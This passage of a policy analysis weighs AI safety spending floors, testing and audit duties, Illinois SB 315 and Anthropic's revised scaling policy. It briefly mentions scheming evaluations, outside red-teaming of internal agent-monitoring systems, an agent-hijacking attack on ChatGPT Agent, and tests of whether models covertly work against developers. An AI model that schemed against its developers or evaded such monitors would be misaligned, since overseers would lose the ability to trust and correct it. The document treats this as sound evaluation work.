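The most serious objection to a spending floor is that a developer can meet it by renaming what it already does. Let *s* be the share it really spends on the intended work, *r* the share of other existing work that it could plausibly call safety, and *F* the floor. If the developer relabels before it spends, the rule's real effect on safety work is

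additional share = *F* − *s* − *r*, or zero if that is negative.

In the example, *s* is 2% for a law meant to promote alignment research. If the law's wording is loose enough to count the other work in the broad definition, *r* is 23%. Floors of 10% and 20% then produce no new alignment research. A floor of one-third adds 8.3 percentage points, or about $0.49 billion, instead of the $1.86 billion its supporters would have expected. If stricter wording cut *r* to 5%, a 10% floor would add 3 points, more than a 20% floor adds under the loose wording.

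A developer could count reinforcement learning from human feedback and reliability engineering as safety spending without being dishonest, since the first is an alignment technique and the second prevents accidents. The same problem of deciding what counts has arisen under laws that mandate spending in other industries, which usually need a list of eligible work and someone to enforce it.

A regulator could check fairly easily whether a rise in a developer's reported safety share reflects new work by requiring the developer to recalculate earlier years using its current categories. If the reported share jumps from 2% to 21%, and the recalculated share for the previous year is 20%, only one point of the increase is new work. Anthropic's 150 engineers would pass this check under the broad definition because they were building products the year before, while a developer that only renamed its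 existing reliability team would fail. The method depends on good records, which is a reason to make developers keep them before any floor takes effect.

### Waste, and spending that buys no safety

Developers might also be unable to spend the money well. One-third of Anthropic's base is $1.98 billion in half a year. Divided among the 119 people Glass.ai found, that is about $17 million of compute each, compared with an average of about $1.1 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees. If the real number is 500, each would still have about $4 million. A team that suddenly receives that much may run wasteful experiments to use up its allocation, and developers would bid against one another for the same few experienced researchers.

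This objection gets weaker as AI systems do more of the research. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. If a plan like this works, a small number of people could use a lot of compute well. A floor that rose over several years, say from 5% to 20%, would leave time to find out whether it does, but would have less effect in the years when developers are moving fastest.

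The waste would be expensive for a company in Anthropic's position. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic wrote that its customers want more compute than it has. Every chip set aside to satisfy a floor can't serve a paying customer or train a model, so both the shadow price of the floor and the temptation to relabel would be high just when the company is growing most quickly.

Spending is also an input to safety, but a spending floor makes it the goal. Suppose the company with an 8% share automates its dangerous-capability tests and saves 3 percentage points without testing any less thoroughly. It is as safe as before, but it is further from meeting the floor and has to find something else to spend on. A rival that runs the same tests less efficiently looks more responsible on paper.

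Some of the most expensive safety decisions involve no spending. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's filing disclosed a delay in training a powerful new model over security concerns. Such a delay can cost a developer far more in lost sales and competitive position than a year of alignment research, but no measure of safety spending would record it. If the developer used the idle chips to serve customers, the share of its spending that goes to safety might not change.

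## Testing and audit requirements

Unlike a spending floor, which regulates what goes into safety work, testing and audit duties regulate the work itself, so a developer can't satisfy them with bookkeeping alone. Their weakness is that nearly every leading developer can already truthfully say that it evaluates its models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that an evaluation usually means giving an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. That description covers both an automated quiz marked overnight and a four-month investigation by six outside researchers.

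Some developers release models without claiming to have tested them for safety. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the Chinese developer had released V3.2 with a system card that mentioned no safety tests. DeepSeek may have run some without publishing the results.

### Five parts of a testing duty

To compare a testing rule with a developer's practice, an analyst has to measure five things separately:

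- which risks the developer tests for, and by what methods;
- at what stage it tests, and in particular whether it does so before its own staff use a model or only before release;
- how much time and effort the tests take;
- who carries them out, and what the testers may see and publish;
- whether a bad result can stop the release.

A rule binds if the developer would otherwise fall short on any one part, however far it exceeds the others. Suppose a developer tests for five risks over eight weeks before each release, and a new law requires tests for three risks over four weeks before internal use. The developer exceeds the law's requirements by two risks and four weeks, but the law still binds because it requires earlier testing. Averaging across the rule's five parts would hide this.

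#### Risks and methods

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined how three companies check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Automatically graded quiz questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Quizzes are the easiest tests to compare between companies, but a model that can answer virology questions can't necessarily coach a novice through laboratory work. A law requiring "biological risk evaluations" would have changed nothing at any of the three companies, while one requiring at least half of the evaluations to be something other than quizzes would have bound only Google DeepMind.

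Some methods are themselves weak. Scheming evaluations look for signs that a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, criticised many of them for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model behaves in other settings. A tick for covering a risk is therefore weak evidence that the developer has measured it.

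#### Before internal use or before release

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it reported that outside testers of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final release candidates.

Some testing happens after release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked it only after it was released, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI found two new security flaws and combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, producing an attack that worked about half the time.

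Testing before release comes too late for some risks, because developers' own staff use new models before the public does. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic had three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026. These models also affected a safety measurement, the recent acceleration in Anthropic's AI progress. The system card for the company's Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR included data from unreleased models and got 1.9 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

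Outside testing of internal models has begun. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models so it could assess the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. The assessment window lasted one month. A law under which every new model had to be tested before internal use would require much more testing.

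#### Time and effort

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) wrote that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. Because the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, they proposed a standard way to describe levels of access. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for developers. In Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* (December 2024), he argued that without hard constraints, a company can easily persuade itself to cut testing "a little bit short" to keep up with competitors.

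The length of some outside projects is public, and it varies widely. METR's *Updates* records that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. In October 2026, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. These projects took three and six person-weeks, and both found new vulnerabilities. Apollo's project at OpenAI took six people four months, or about 104 person-weeks.

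None of these figures measures how long a developer spends testing a finished model before releasing it. That interval matters most under competitive pressure, and there is much less evidence about it. For each model, a regulator could ask for the dates when internal use began, the tests ended, and the developer released it.

#### Who does the testing

Developers run most tests themselves, and outside testers depend on them for access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access and tokens (credit for using their models). Donors support METR instead, and they committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR has also tested DeepSeek models without the company's involvement, but such tests can begin only after release.

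Outside testers still depend on the developer when they work for free. Some contracts bar them from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, including one that Reuters saw and described in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The information a developer most wants to protect can also be what a reader needs to judge a model's risks.

#### Whether a bad result can stop a release

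In most cases, the developer decides what happens after a bad result, under rules it wrote and can change. Anthropic's October 2024 policy promised that if a model came close to certain dangerous capabilities, the company would delay its release until it could contain the risk. But Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that by the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had dropped a 2023 commitment to define the next, stricter safety level before reaching the level it applied to that model. Anthropic answered that it had replaced the 2023 policy and still defined capability thresholds for the stricter level, though without the detailed warning tests it had promised.

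Outside reviewers can publish critical findings without having the power to enforce them. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the report did not cover. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought in November that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. This was her personal view and did not automatically trigger any action.

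The federal government may already act as an informal check on frontier model releases. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents such releases on unspecified criteria. If so, the government would block some releases even without a new testing law, but outsiders can't predict when.

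### Four developers compared

The table combines system cards with published accounts of outside tests. A dash means that these accounts give no evidence.

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, misalignment, automated research | For GPT-5: autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning, cyberattacks | Biological weapons, mostly by quiz | None reported for V3.2 |
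| Stage | Before release; some internal models | Before release; some internal models | Some internal models | Outside tests after release |
| Time | METR: 3 weeks on monitoring, 11 weeks on research speed | METR and Redwood: 3 weeks; Apollo: 4 months | One-month METR window | — |
| Testers | Own staff, METR, SecureBio | Own staff, CAISI, UK AISI, METR, Apollo and others | Own staff, METR | METR, without DeepSeek's involvement |
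| Power to stop | Company decides | Company decides | — | Outsiders cannot recall published weights |

Anthropic and OpenAI look similar in all five rows of the table, and DeepSeek differs from them in nearly every one. Some rules would still affect the two American companies differently. For instance, a limit on quizzes would affect OpenAI before Anthropic. The effect of a requirement to let outsiders publish freely would depend on contract terms that the table leaves out.

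### What testing costs

Most evaluations involve few people compared with the size of the companies. If a skilled evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, a three-week project by one person costs about $29,000, and Apollo's six people for four months cost $1 million. If Apollo's tests also used 1,000 chips for two weeks, at the $2 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu used, computing would add about $670,000, for a total of roughly $1.7 million.

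Delay can cost far more. Anthropic's published accounts imply revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $184 million a day. Suppose that a new model would raise revenue by 5%, and that the company keeps 85% of the extra money after paying for the chips that serve customers, about the same proportion as in the first half of the year. Each day of delay then costs

$184 million × 0.05 × 0.85 = $7.8 million.

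A two-week delay costs about $110 million, 65 times as much as the tests. The delay would cost more than the tests even if the new model raised revenue by only a tenth of 1%.

The 5% is an assumption, and it may be too high for a company that already lacks the chips to meet demand. Some of the sales would also be delayed rather than lost, but a customer who switches to a rival during the delay may not return. The calculation also assumes that nothing else is holding up the release. If safety tests run alongside other preparations, or start on early checkpoints, they may add no delay.

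Testing before internal use slows the developer's own research, because its researchers have to wait for the new model. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration, though it considered both figures very uncertain. By those estimates, if Anthropic went back to the AI tools of October 2025 for two weeks, it would progress about 40% more slowly than it does now and lose nearly six days of progress. It would lose less if it kept using its previous model while testing the next one.

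These costs suggest that developers will resist a required waiting period more than a required test. A yearly audit involves no waiting, since it covers what the company has already done.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York do not require the kind of audit that SB 315 does, so its audit requirement does not overlap with their laws.

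The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section largely repeats California's duties on frameworks, model reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later.

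The audit has to meet several conditions:

- The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.
- Neither party may have "a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay for the audit, but not according to its result.
- The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises or restrict note-taking.
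- The report covers whether the developer "substantially complied", any material deviations, its internal controls and the auditor's methods.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework, but does not have to test a model or judge whether the framework is any good. The statute leaves the methods, timing and amount of effort in testing largely to the developer, and it gives the auditor no power to stop a release. If a developer commits in its framework to eight weeks of tests before release, the auditor has to check whether they took place, and the state can fine the developer if they did not.

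The legislature passed the bill on 29 May 2026, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. By the end of 2025, METR had reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report and OpenAI's methods for testing its gpt-oss models, but neither review audited the whole company's compliance. The bill's audit requirement therefore exceeded prior practice at every major developer, though several have since agreed to far more outside review.

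#### Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. By 15 October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public.

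This arrangement goes further than the Illinois audit in some ways. METR can look for risks that Anthropic's framework does not mention, while a statutory auditor could limit itself to what the framework promises. But the arrangement is voluntary and does not require METR to give a yearly verdict on compliance.

Redactions can also make a review much less useful to the public. METR's separate 11-week study of Anthropic's research was published on 5 November without most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could have shown other developers how to go faster. Illinois allows redactions for trade secrets and public safety, so its audits may have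 the same problem.

Anthropic's first named evaluator, Faculty, might not qualify as an auditor under the Illinois law. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will fund the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. The fee does not disqualify Faculty in Illinois, but the joint business might count as a disqualifying financial interest. The statute does not define that term, so the question may go to the Attorney General.

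#### OpenAI

Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internals during training.

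These are serious projects, but thezvi argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall short of Altman's promise. They are short pilots, and the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages or speak to whomever they like. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the central question in an Illinois audit. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher OpenAI had recently fired, recalled asking colleagues why they were still negotiating small improvements in access after Altman had promised so much more.

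ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the projects to its obligations under the White House Accord. The Accord commits its signatories to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Since an evaluator is enough, a company could keep that promise for years through narrow research projects without commissioning a compliance audit.

#### Google, Meta and xAI

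Google and Meta took part in METR's one-month pilot. Both companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. xAI was not one of the four participants. METR's list of its reviews includes none devoted to xAI, although the company has given METR access to models. Google, Meta and xAI all signed the Accord.

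#### For whom the audit would bind

The percentages below are rough judgements. Each is the chance that the developer would not commission an equivalent yearly audit in 2028 if neither Illinois nor Congress required one, assuming the law covers the developer by then.

| Developer | Main gap in current outside review | Chance that the audit binds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No yearly verdict on compliance | 65% |
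| OpenAI | Narrow pilots; no check of compliance with its framework | 80% |
| Google and Meta | One short pilot | 85% |
| xAI | No comparable review | 95% |

The estimate for Anthropic is the least certain, because METR could turn its present work into something close to an audit in a year. All the percentages should fall if the Accord's signatories settle on full compliance audits, and rise if companies let the pledges lapse once the public loses interest in this year's incidents. The companies made the pledges after Illinois passed its law, and might have been preparing for it.

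The effect on safety could still be small. An auditor could hold xAI to very little because its framework is loosely worded. A developer with detailed commitments has more to lose from an audit, so it has a reason to make them vaguer before 2028. The audit may therefore be most useful at a company that has already promised a lot and would be embarrassed to weaken its commitments.

The penalties are also low. A developer that fails to arrange an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. An audit that takes eight people six months would cost $2 million at the rate assumed earlier, so paying the first fine would be cheaper than paying for the audit. A large company would probably comply anyway, but to avoid the bad publicity of a lawsuit from the Attorney General rather than to avoid the fine.

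Anthropic and others helped shape the audit requirement before it passed. Amendments clarified the auditor's qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of proprietary information, according to Rewind 93.5, an Illinois radio station. FMG Law noted that the audit remained contentious among some industry groups.

### What the federal proposals would add

The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have required audits twice as often as Illinois will, though the bill is still under revision. If the bill became law, complying with it would also satisfy Illinois law, including the state's audit requirement, provided that Illinois considered the federal requirements at least substantially equivalent.

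Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI. Anthropic's draft should be compared with the company's practice at the time of a vote. If Congress wrote METR's current terms into law unchanged, the bill would bind mainly Anthropic's rivals, because Anthropic would have little to change while OpenAI would have to open up much further.

ARI's blueprint would change more. In it, ARI extends its complaint about SB 53 to the state laws in general, arguing that none of them guarantees that the practices in a framework are adequate. A developer could pass every Illinois audit by faithfully following a weak framework.

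The blueprint separates compliance assurance, which checks whether a developer follows its framework, from adequacy assurance, which checks whether the framework meets minimum federal standards. Accredited private firms could eventually do much of the compliance assurance, but the government would always remain responsible for adequacy assurance.

| Part | Illinois SB 315 | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
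| Risks | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, loss of control | Those areas, plus automated AI research and harmful manipulation |
| Stage | Developer describes its approach to release and extensive internal use | Federal standards cover release and internal use |
| Time and effort | Developer decides | Developer justifies its methods; examiners review continuously |
| Testers | Developer's choice; yearly compliance audit | Government examiners first, private firms later |
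| Power to stop | Only what the developer's framework provides | Frameworks must include stopping conditions; government may issue emergency orders |

An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Such orders would be a large change from Illinois law, under which the state can fine a developer after a breach but can't use the audit to halt a model. ARI would cover developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spend at least $100 million a year on training. That would include a well-funded developer with no revenue, which the Illinois revenue test excludes.

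The adequacy standards would probably bind even Anthropic in some area, but nobody has written them yet, so it is unclear how tightly. ARI chose its list of risks with developers' current testing capabilities in mind, so the first standards might not go far beyond existing practice. They could rise later, because the blueprint lets regulators use one company's stronger safeguards as evidence of what others can do. A developer might then hesitate to demonstrate an expensive new safeguard because it could become compulsory.

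The plan also needs examiners. ARI acknowledges that no healthy market of independent verifiers exists yet, and the government would have to compete with AI companies for staff. A legal duty to test adequately would achieve little if the regulator had too few people to tell adequate tests from inadequate ones.

### The case for flexible duties

Testing methods go out of date quickly, which gives developers a good reason to resist detailed testing rules. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A law requiring those methods would have made companies keep running chatbot tests after their models began to act as agents. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as they move from single models to groups of interacting agents, and called the situation "a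 mess".

A required test can also take up the time of experts who would otherwise look for new dangers. If 20 specialists spend half their time on a statutory checklist that no longer reveals anything, the company loses ten people's work and nobody is safer. A flexible duty lets them change the test as soon as they find a better one.

The science of evaluation may change every few months, which is a much stronger argument against fixing test methods in law than against other testing requirements. It does not justify concealing when a test took place, how long it lasted or whether the testers could publish their findings. A law could let the developer and its evaluators choose the test, but still require the developer to run it before internal use and to explain publicly any decision to proceed after a bad result.

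## Estimating what developers would have done without the rule

Whether the Illinois audit requirement binds OpenAI depends on what audit, if any, OpenAI would have commissioned in 2028 without the law, which nobody can observe. The natural starting point for an estimate is the developer's record before the law, although the same record can be consistent with the law having a large effect or none.

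### Why prior compliance doesn't settle the question

Suppose a developer tests each new model for six weeks before release, and a new law requires four, so the developer already complies. If competition would have cut its testing to two weeks, and it obeys the law, the law adds at least two weeks. It adds three if the developer stops at five weeks, perhaps to leave a margin for mistakes. If the developer would have kept testing for six weeks without the law, the law adds nothing.

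Evidence that a developer fell short of a requirement before it took effect also doesn't prove that the requirement changed what the developer did. If a developer that tests for two weeks was about to move to five anyway, a four-week minimum adds nothing, even though testing rises by three weeks just as the law takes effect.

| Weeks before the law | Weeks required | Weeks later, without the law | Weeks later, with the law | Change over time | Effect of the law |
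|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 | +2 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | +3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | +2 | +2 |

The change over time equals the law's effect only in the second and fourth rows, where the developer would have changed nothing without the law.

The effect of a legal minimum depends on how likely the developer is to fall below it without the law. An analyst who is unsure what would have happened should therefore calculate the law's effect in each possible case and then average those effects. Suppose that, without the law, the six-week developer had a 30% chance of dropping to two weeks, a 50% chance of dropping to five and a 20% chance of staying at six. The average is 4.3 weeks, which is above the four-week minimum and seems to show that the law does nothing. But the law adds two weeks in the first case and nothing in the others, so its expected effect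 is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 weeks.

### Early compliance, friendly laws and competition

If developers comply before a rule takes effect, a baseline measured on its start date will understate the rule's effect. For example, if a developer moves from three weeks of testing to five between the proposal of a five-week minimum and its start date, that baseline will miss the whole effect. The EU's Code of Practice may have had this kind of early effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of what AI companies disclose, reports that Google had added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework. The Code lists the same risk, and the EU's penalties were still months away.

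Anticipation can also make a law look more effective than it is. A developer that was about to lengthen its testing may wait until it knows the final wording of a bill. The longer testing then looks like an effect of the law, even though the developer would have started it sooner without the bill.

A failed bill offers a partial test of whether developers act in anticipation of a rule. If they wrote safety policies in 2024 only because they expected SB 1047, they should have relaxed those policies after Newsom vetoed the bill that September. But Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 just over three months later, so developers had little time to conclude that regulation was no longer likely.

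Developers also support laws that resemble what they already do, which raises prior compliance with the laws that pass. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), Anthropic praised SB 1047 for requiring safety protocols while leaving their details to the companies. Anthropic said it invests heavily in safety and wanted the law to encourage the same attitude across the industry.

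The legislature made SB 53 easier on companies as the bill advanced. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, and kept assessments of internal-use risks out of public view. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported that legislators had narrowed the bill to cover only large AI programs the week before Anthropic endorsed it. According to a California State Senate press release, the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". High prior compliance therefore partly reflects how the legislature wrote the bill, and is weak evidence of what developers would have done next without it.

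Practice also changes for reasons unrelated to a law, mainly competition. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that a company that slows down loses ground to competitors who won't, and that the pressure grows with the commercial stakes. If competition shortens a developer's testing by half a week every quarter, a developer that starts at six weeks will reach a required minimum of four weeks after one year. An evaluation at that point would find no effect, but one a year later would find an effect of two weeks, because without the rule testing would have fallen to two weeks.

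Developers' safety practices can also become stricter over time. In the autumn of 2026, after a summer of security incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators into their companies, although no law required it.

### Do treaties change what states do?

Political scientists have argued over the same problem for decades, because states choose which treaties to write and which to sign. By the 1990s, several researchers had found that states generally kept their treaties with little enforcement. They concluded that states should respond to violations with better management rather than punishment, under future agreements as well.

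Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted most of these facts but rejected the advice. They argued that states often write treaties that require little more than what they would do anyway, so a high rate of compliance may only show that the treaty is shallow. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. This is almost exactly the test of whether a safety requirement binds.

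Their argument affects how far one can generalise from SB 53. Suppose every covered developer complies with it for three years without a fine. That would be weak evidence that developers would obey a demanding standard, such as a federal rule on the adequacy of their safeguards, without enforcement. The developers might have complied with SB 53 because it cost them little.

But a shallow treaty can become deep if a state's interests change after it signs, because an obligation to do what it would have done anyway may begin to constrain it. High compliance in the first year is consistent with this, so Downs and colleagues' warning doesn't refute the claim that a law can lock in existing practice.

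A later dispute concerned Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, which commits governments not to restrict payments for trade and other current business. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted it were less likely to impose such restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether the commitment had caused this or whether the governments that signed had already meant to keep payments open. She argued that an analyst has to account for every reason a state signs, including reasons that nobody can observe directly. After doing so, she found little sign that the commitment itself constrained governments.

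Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed that selection was a problem but argued that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. Proof that willing states sign therefore doesn't show that signing has no effect. They also criticised the strong assumptions behind von Stein's statistical method, and calculated that selection bias explained little of the gap between her estimate and the original one.

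Both sides could be partly right if, for example, companies that sign a testing pledge test for six weeks on average, companies that refuse test for two, and the signatories would have tested for five without the pledge.

difference between the groups = effect of the pledge + effect of selection

6 − 2 = (6 − 5) + (5 − 2)

The pledge accounts for one week of the four-week difference between developers that signed it and those that didn't, and selection accounts for the other three. Outsiders can observe the six weeks that signatories spent and the two weeks that non-signatories spent, but the pledge's effect depends on the five weeks that signatories would have spent without it, which outsiders can't observe.

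Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice. In the 2025 Transparency Index, the eight companies that had signed at least part of it scored 11.2 points higher, out of 100, than the five that had not. Much of this gap comes from IBM, which scored 95; without IBM, it falls to about four points. Wan and colleagues believed that the Code had come too late to affect how much the companies disclosed. If so, nearly all of the gap reflects existing differences between the two groups, and an 11-point gap in a later year would not show that the Code had increased disclosure.

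A developer can't decline SB 53 in the same way, except by staying below the law's thresholds. For a statute, most of the selection happens earlier, while legislators and companies settle the text.

### Are voluntary practices weakening?

If Anthropic was right that developers would face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programmes without SB 53, voluntary practices should have weakened where no law required them.

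#### What companies disclose

The Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about how they build and test their main model and how people use it. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. Scoring error is unlikely to explain the 17-point fall, because two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs in the latest edition and agreed on 89.4% of them.

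Changes in method explain some of it. Only nine of the 100 indicators were the same in 2025 as in 2024; 55 were new, and the researchers tightened some of the rest. They also added companies that disclose little, such as xAI. In 2024, all the companies wrote their own reports, which led them to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, six of the 13 refused or failed to write one, so the researchers collected the evidence themselves. Those six scored about half as much as the others.

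Following the same companies removes one of these problems. The table covers the five large developers that the Index has scored in all three editions.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average | 38 | 50 | 38 |

All five fell in the last year, by 11 points on average, which took them back to their 2023 level. Meta and OpenAI fell much more than the other three. Anthropic's five-point fall means little, because the company wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025.

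The best evidence of retreat is information that a company used to publish and then withheld. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but disclosed no provider in 2025. The system card for GPT-4 described how OpenAI detected misuse and when it warned, suspended or banned users, while the card for o3 contained much less about enforcement. Meta had published the number of chips it trained on, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours, and it released no technical report.

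Companies gave commercial reasons for disclosing little. Google wrote that figures on compute, combined with other technical details, could reveal its approach to competitors and help people attack its models. Anthropic repeated one answer for 27 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantages. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. These pressures grow as the industry gets more competitive and more valuable, which fits Anthropic's prediction.

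However, SB 53 doesn't require most of the information the companies withheld, such as the name of a developer's cloud provider or the number of chips it uses. The trend is less clear on subjects closer to the statute. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect model weights, whereas Wang and colleagues had found a few months earlier that most signatories of the White House commitments had published nothing on the subject. The Index caused part of this improvement, because some companies published the information in response to the researchers' questions.

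The law had more room to change model reports. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had each evaluated its model's risks before release and published the results at release. Google, Meta and xAI had not done both, at least by the Index's standard.

#### Promises to pause

The clearest retreat came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training".

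SB 53 had then been in force for almost eight weeks, and it did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing the pledge. It probably could not have, because the pledge was in Anthropic's voluntary policy rather than its legal compliance framework. A developer can still withdraw its most demanding promises if it keeps them out of its legal framework.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change:

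- Its models had come close to the policy's danger thresholds, but tests could not show whether they had crossed them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, and slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results after newer models had already arrived.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so the thresholds had not prompted governments or other companies to act.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels alone. A RAND report judged that the strongest standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

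Whether a law would have preserved the pledge depends on which of these reasons mattered more. If the problem was that nobody could tell when a model had crossed a threshold, a law with the same thresholds would have had the same problem. If Anthropic was unwilling to bear the burden alone, a law that also covered its rivals might have preserved the pledge. Anthropic gives both reasons and doesn't rank them.

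Anthropic's new policy exchanges a firm commitment for more disclosure. The company promised risk reports every three to six months, outside review of those reports in some circumstances, and public goals on which it grades its own progress. Anthropic also reported that the old policy had led it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, so the voluntary promise seems to have bound the company at the lower safety levels. However, Anthropic has an interest in presenting its past policy as a success.

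People disagree about how firm the pledge was. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A LessWrong commenter discussing the post cited an earlier description of such commitments, which promised to delay development "if needed", and thought it would be odd to read into it an unstated exception for competitors' behavior. If Anthropic had always reserved the right to follow its rivals, the old pledge was a weaker baseline than many readers assumed.

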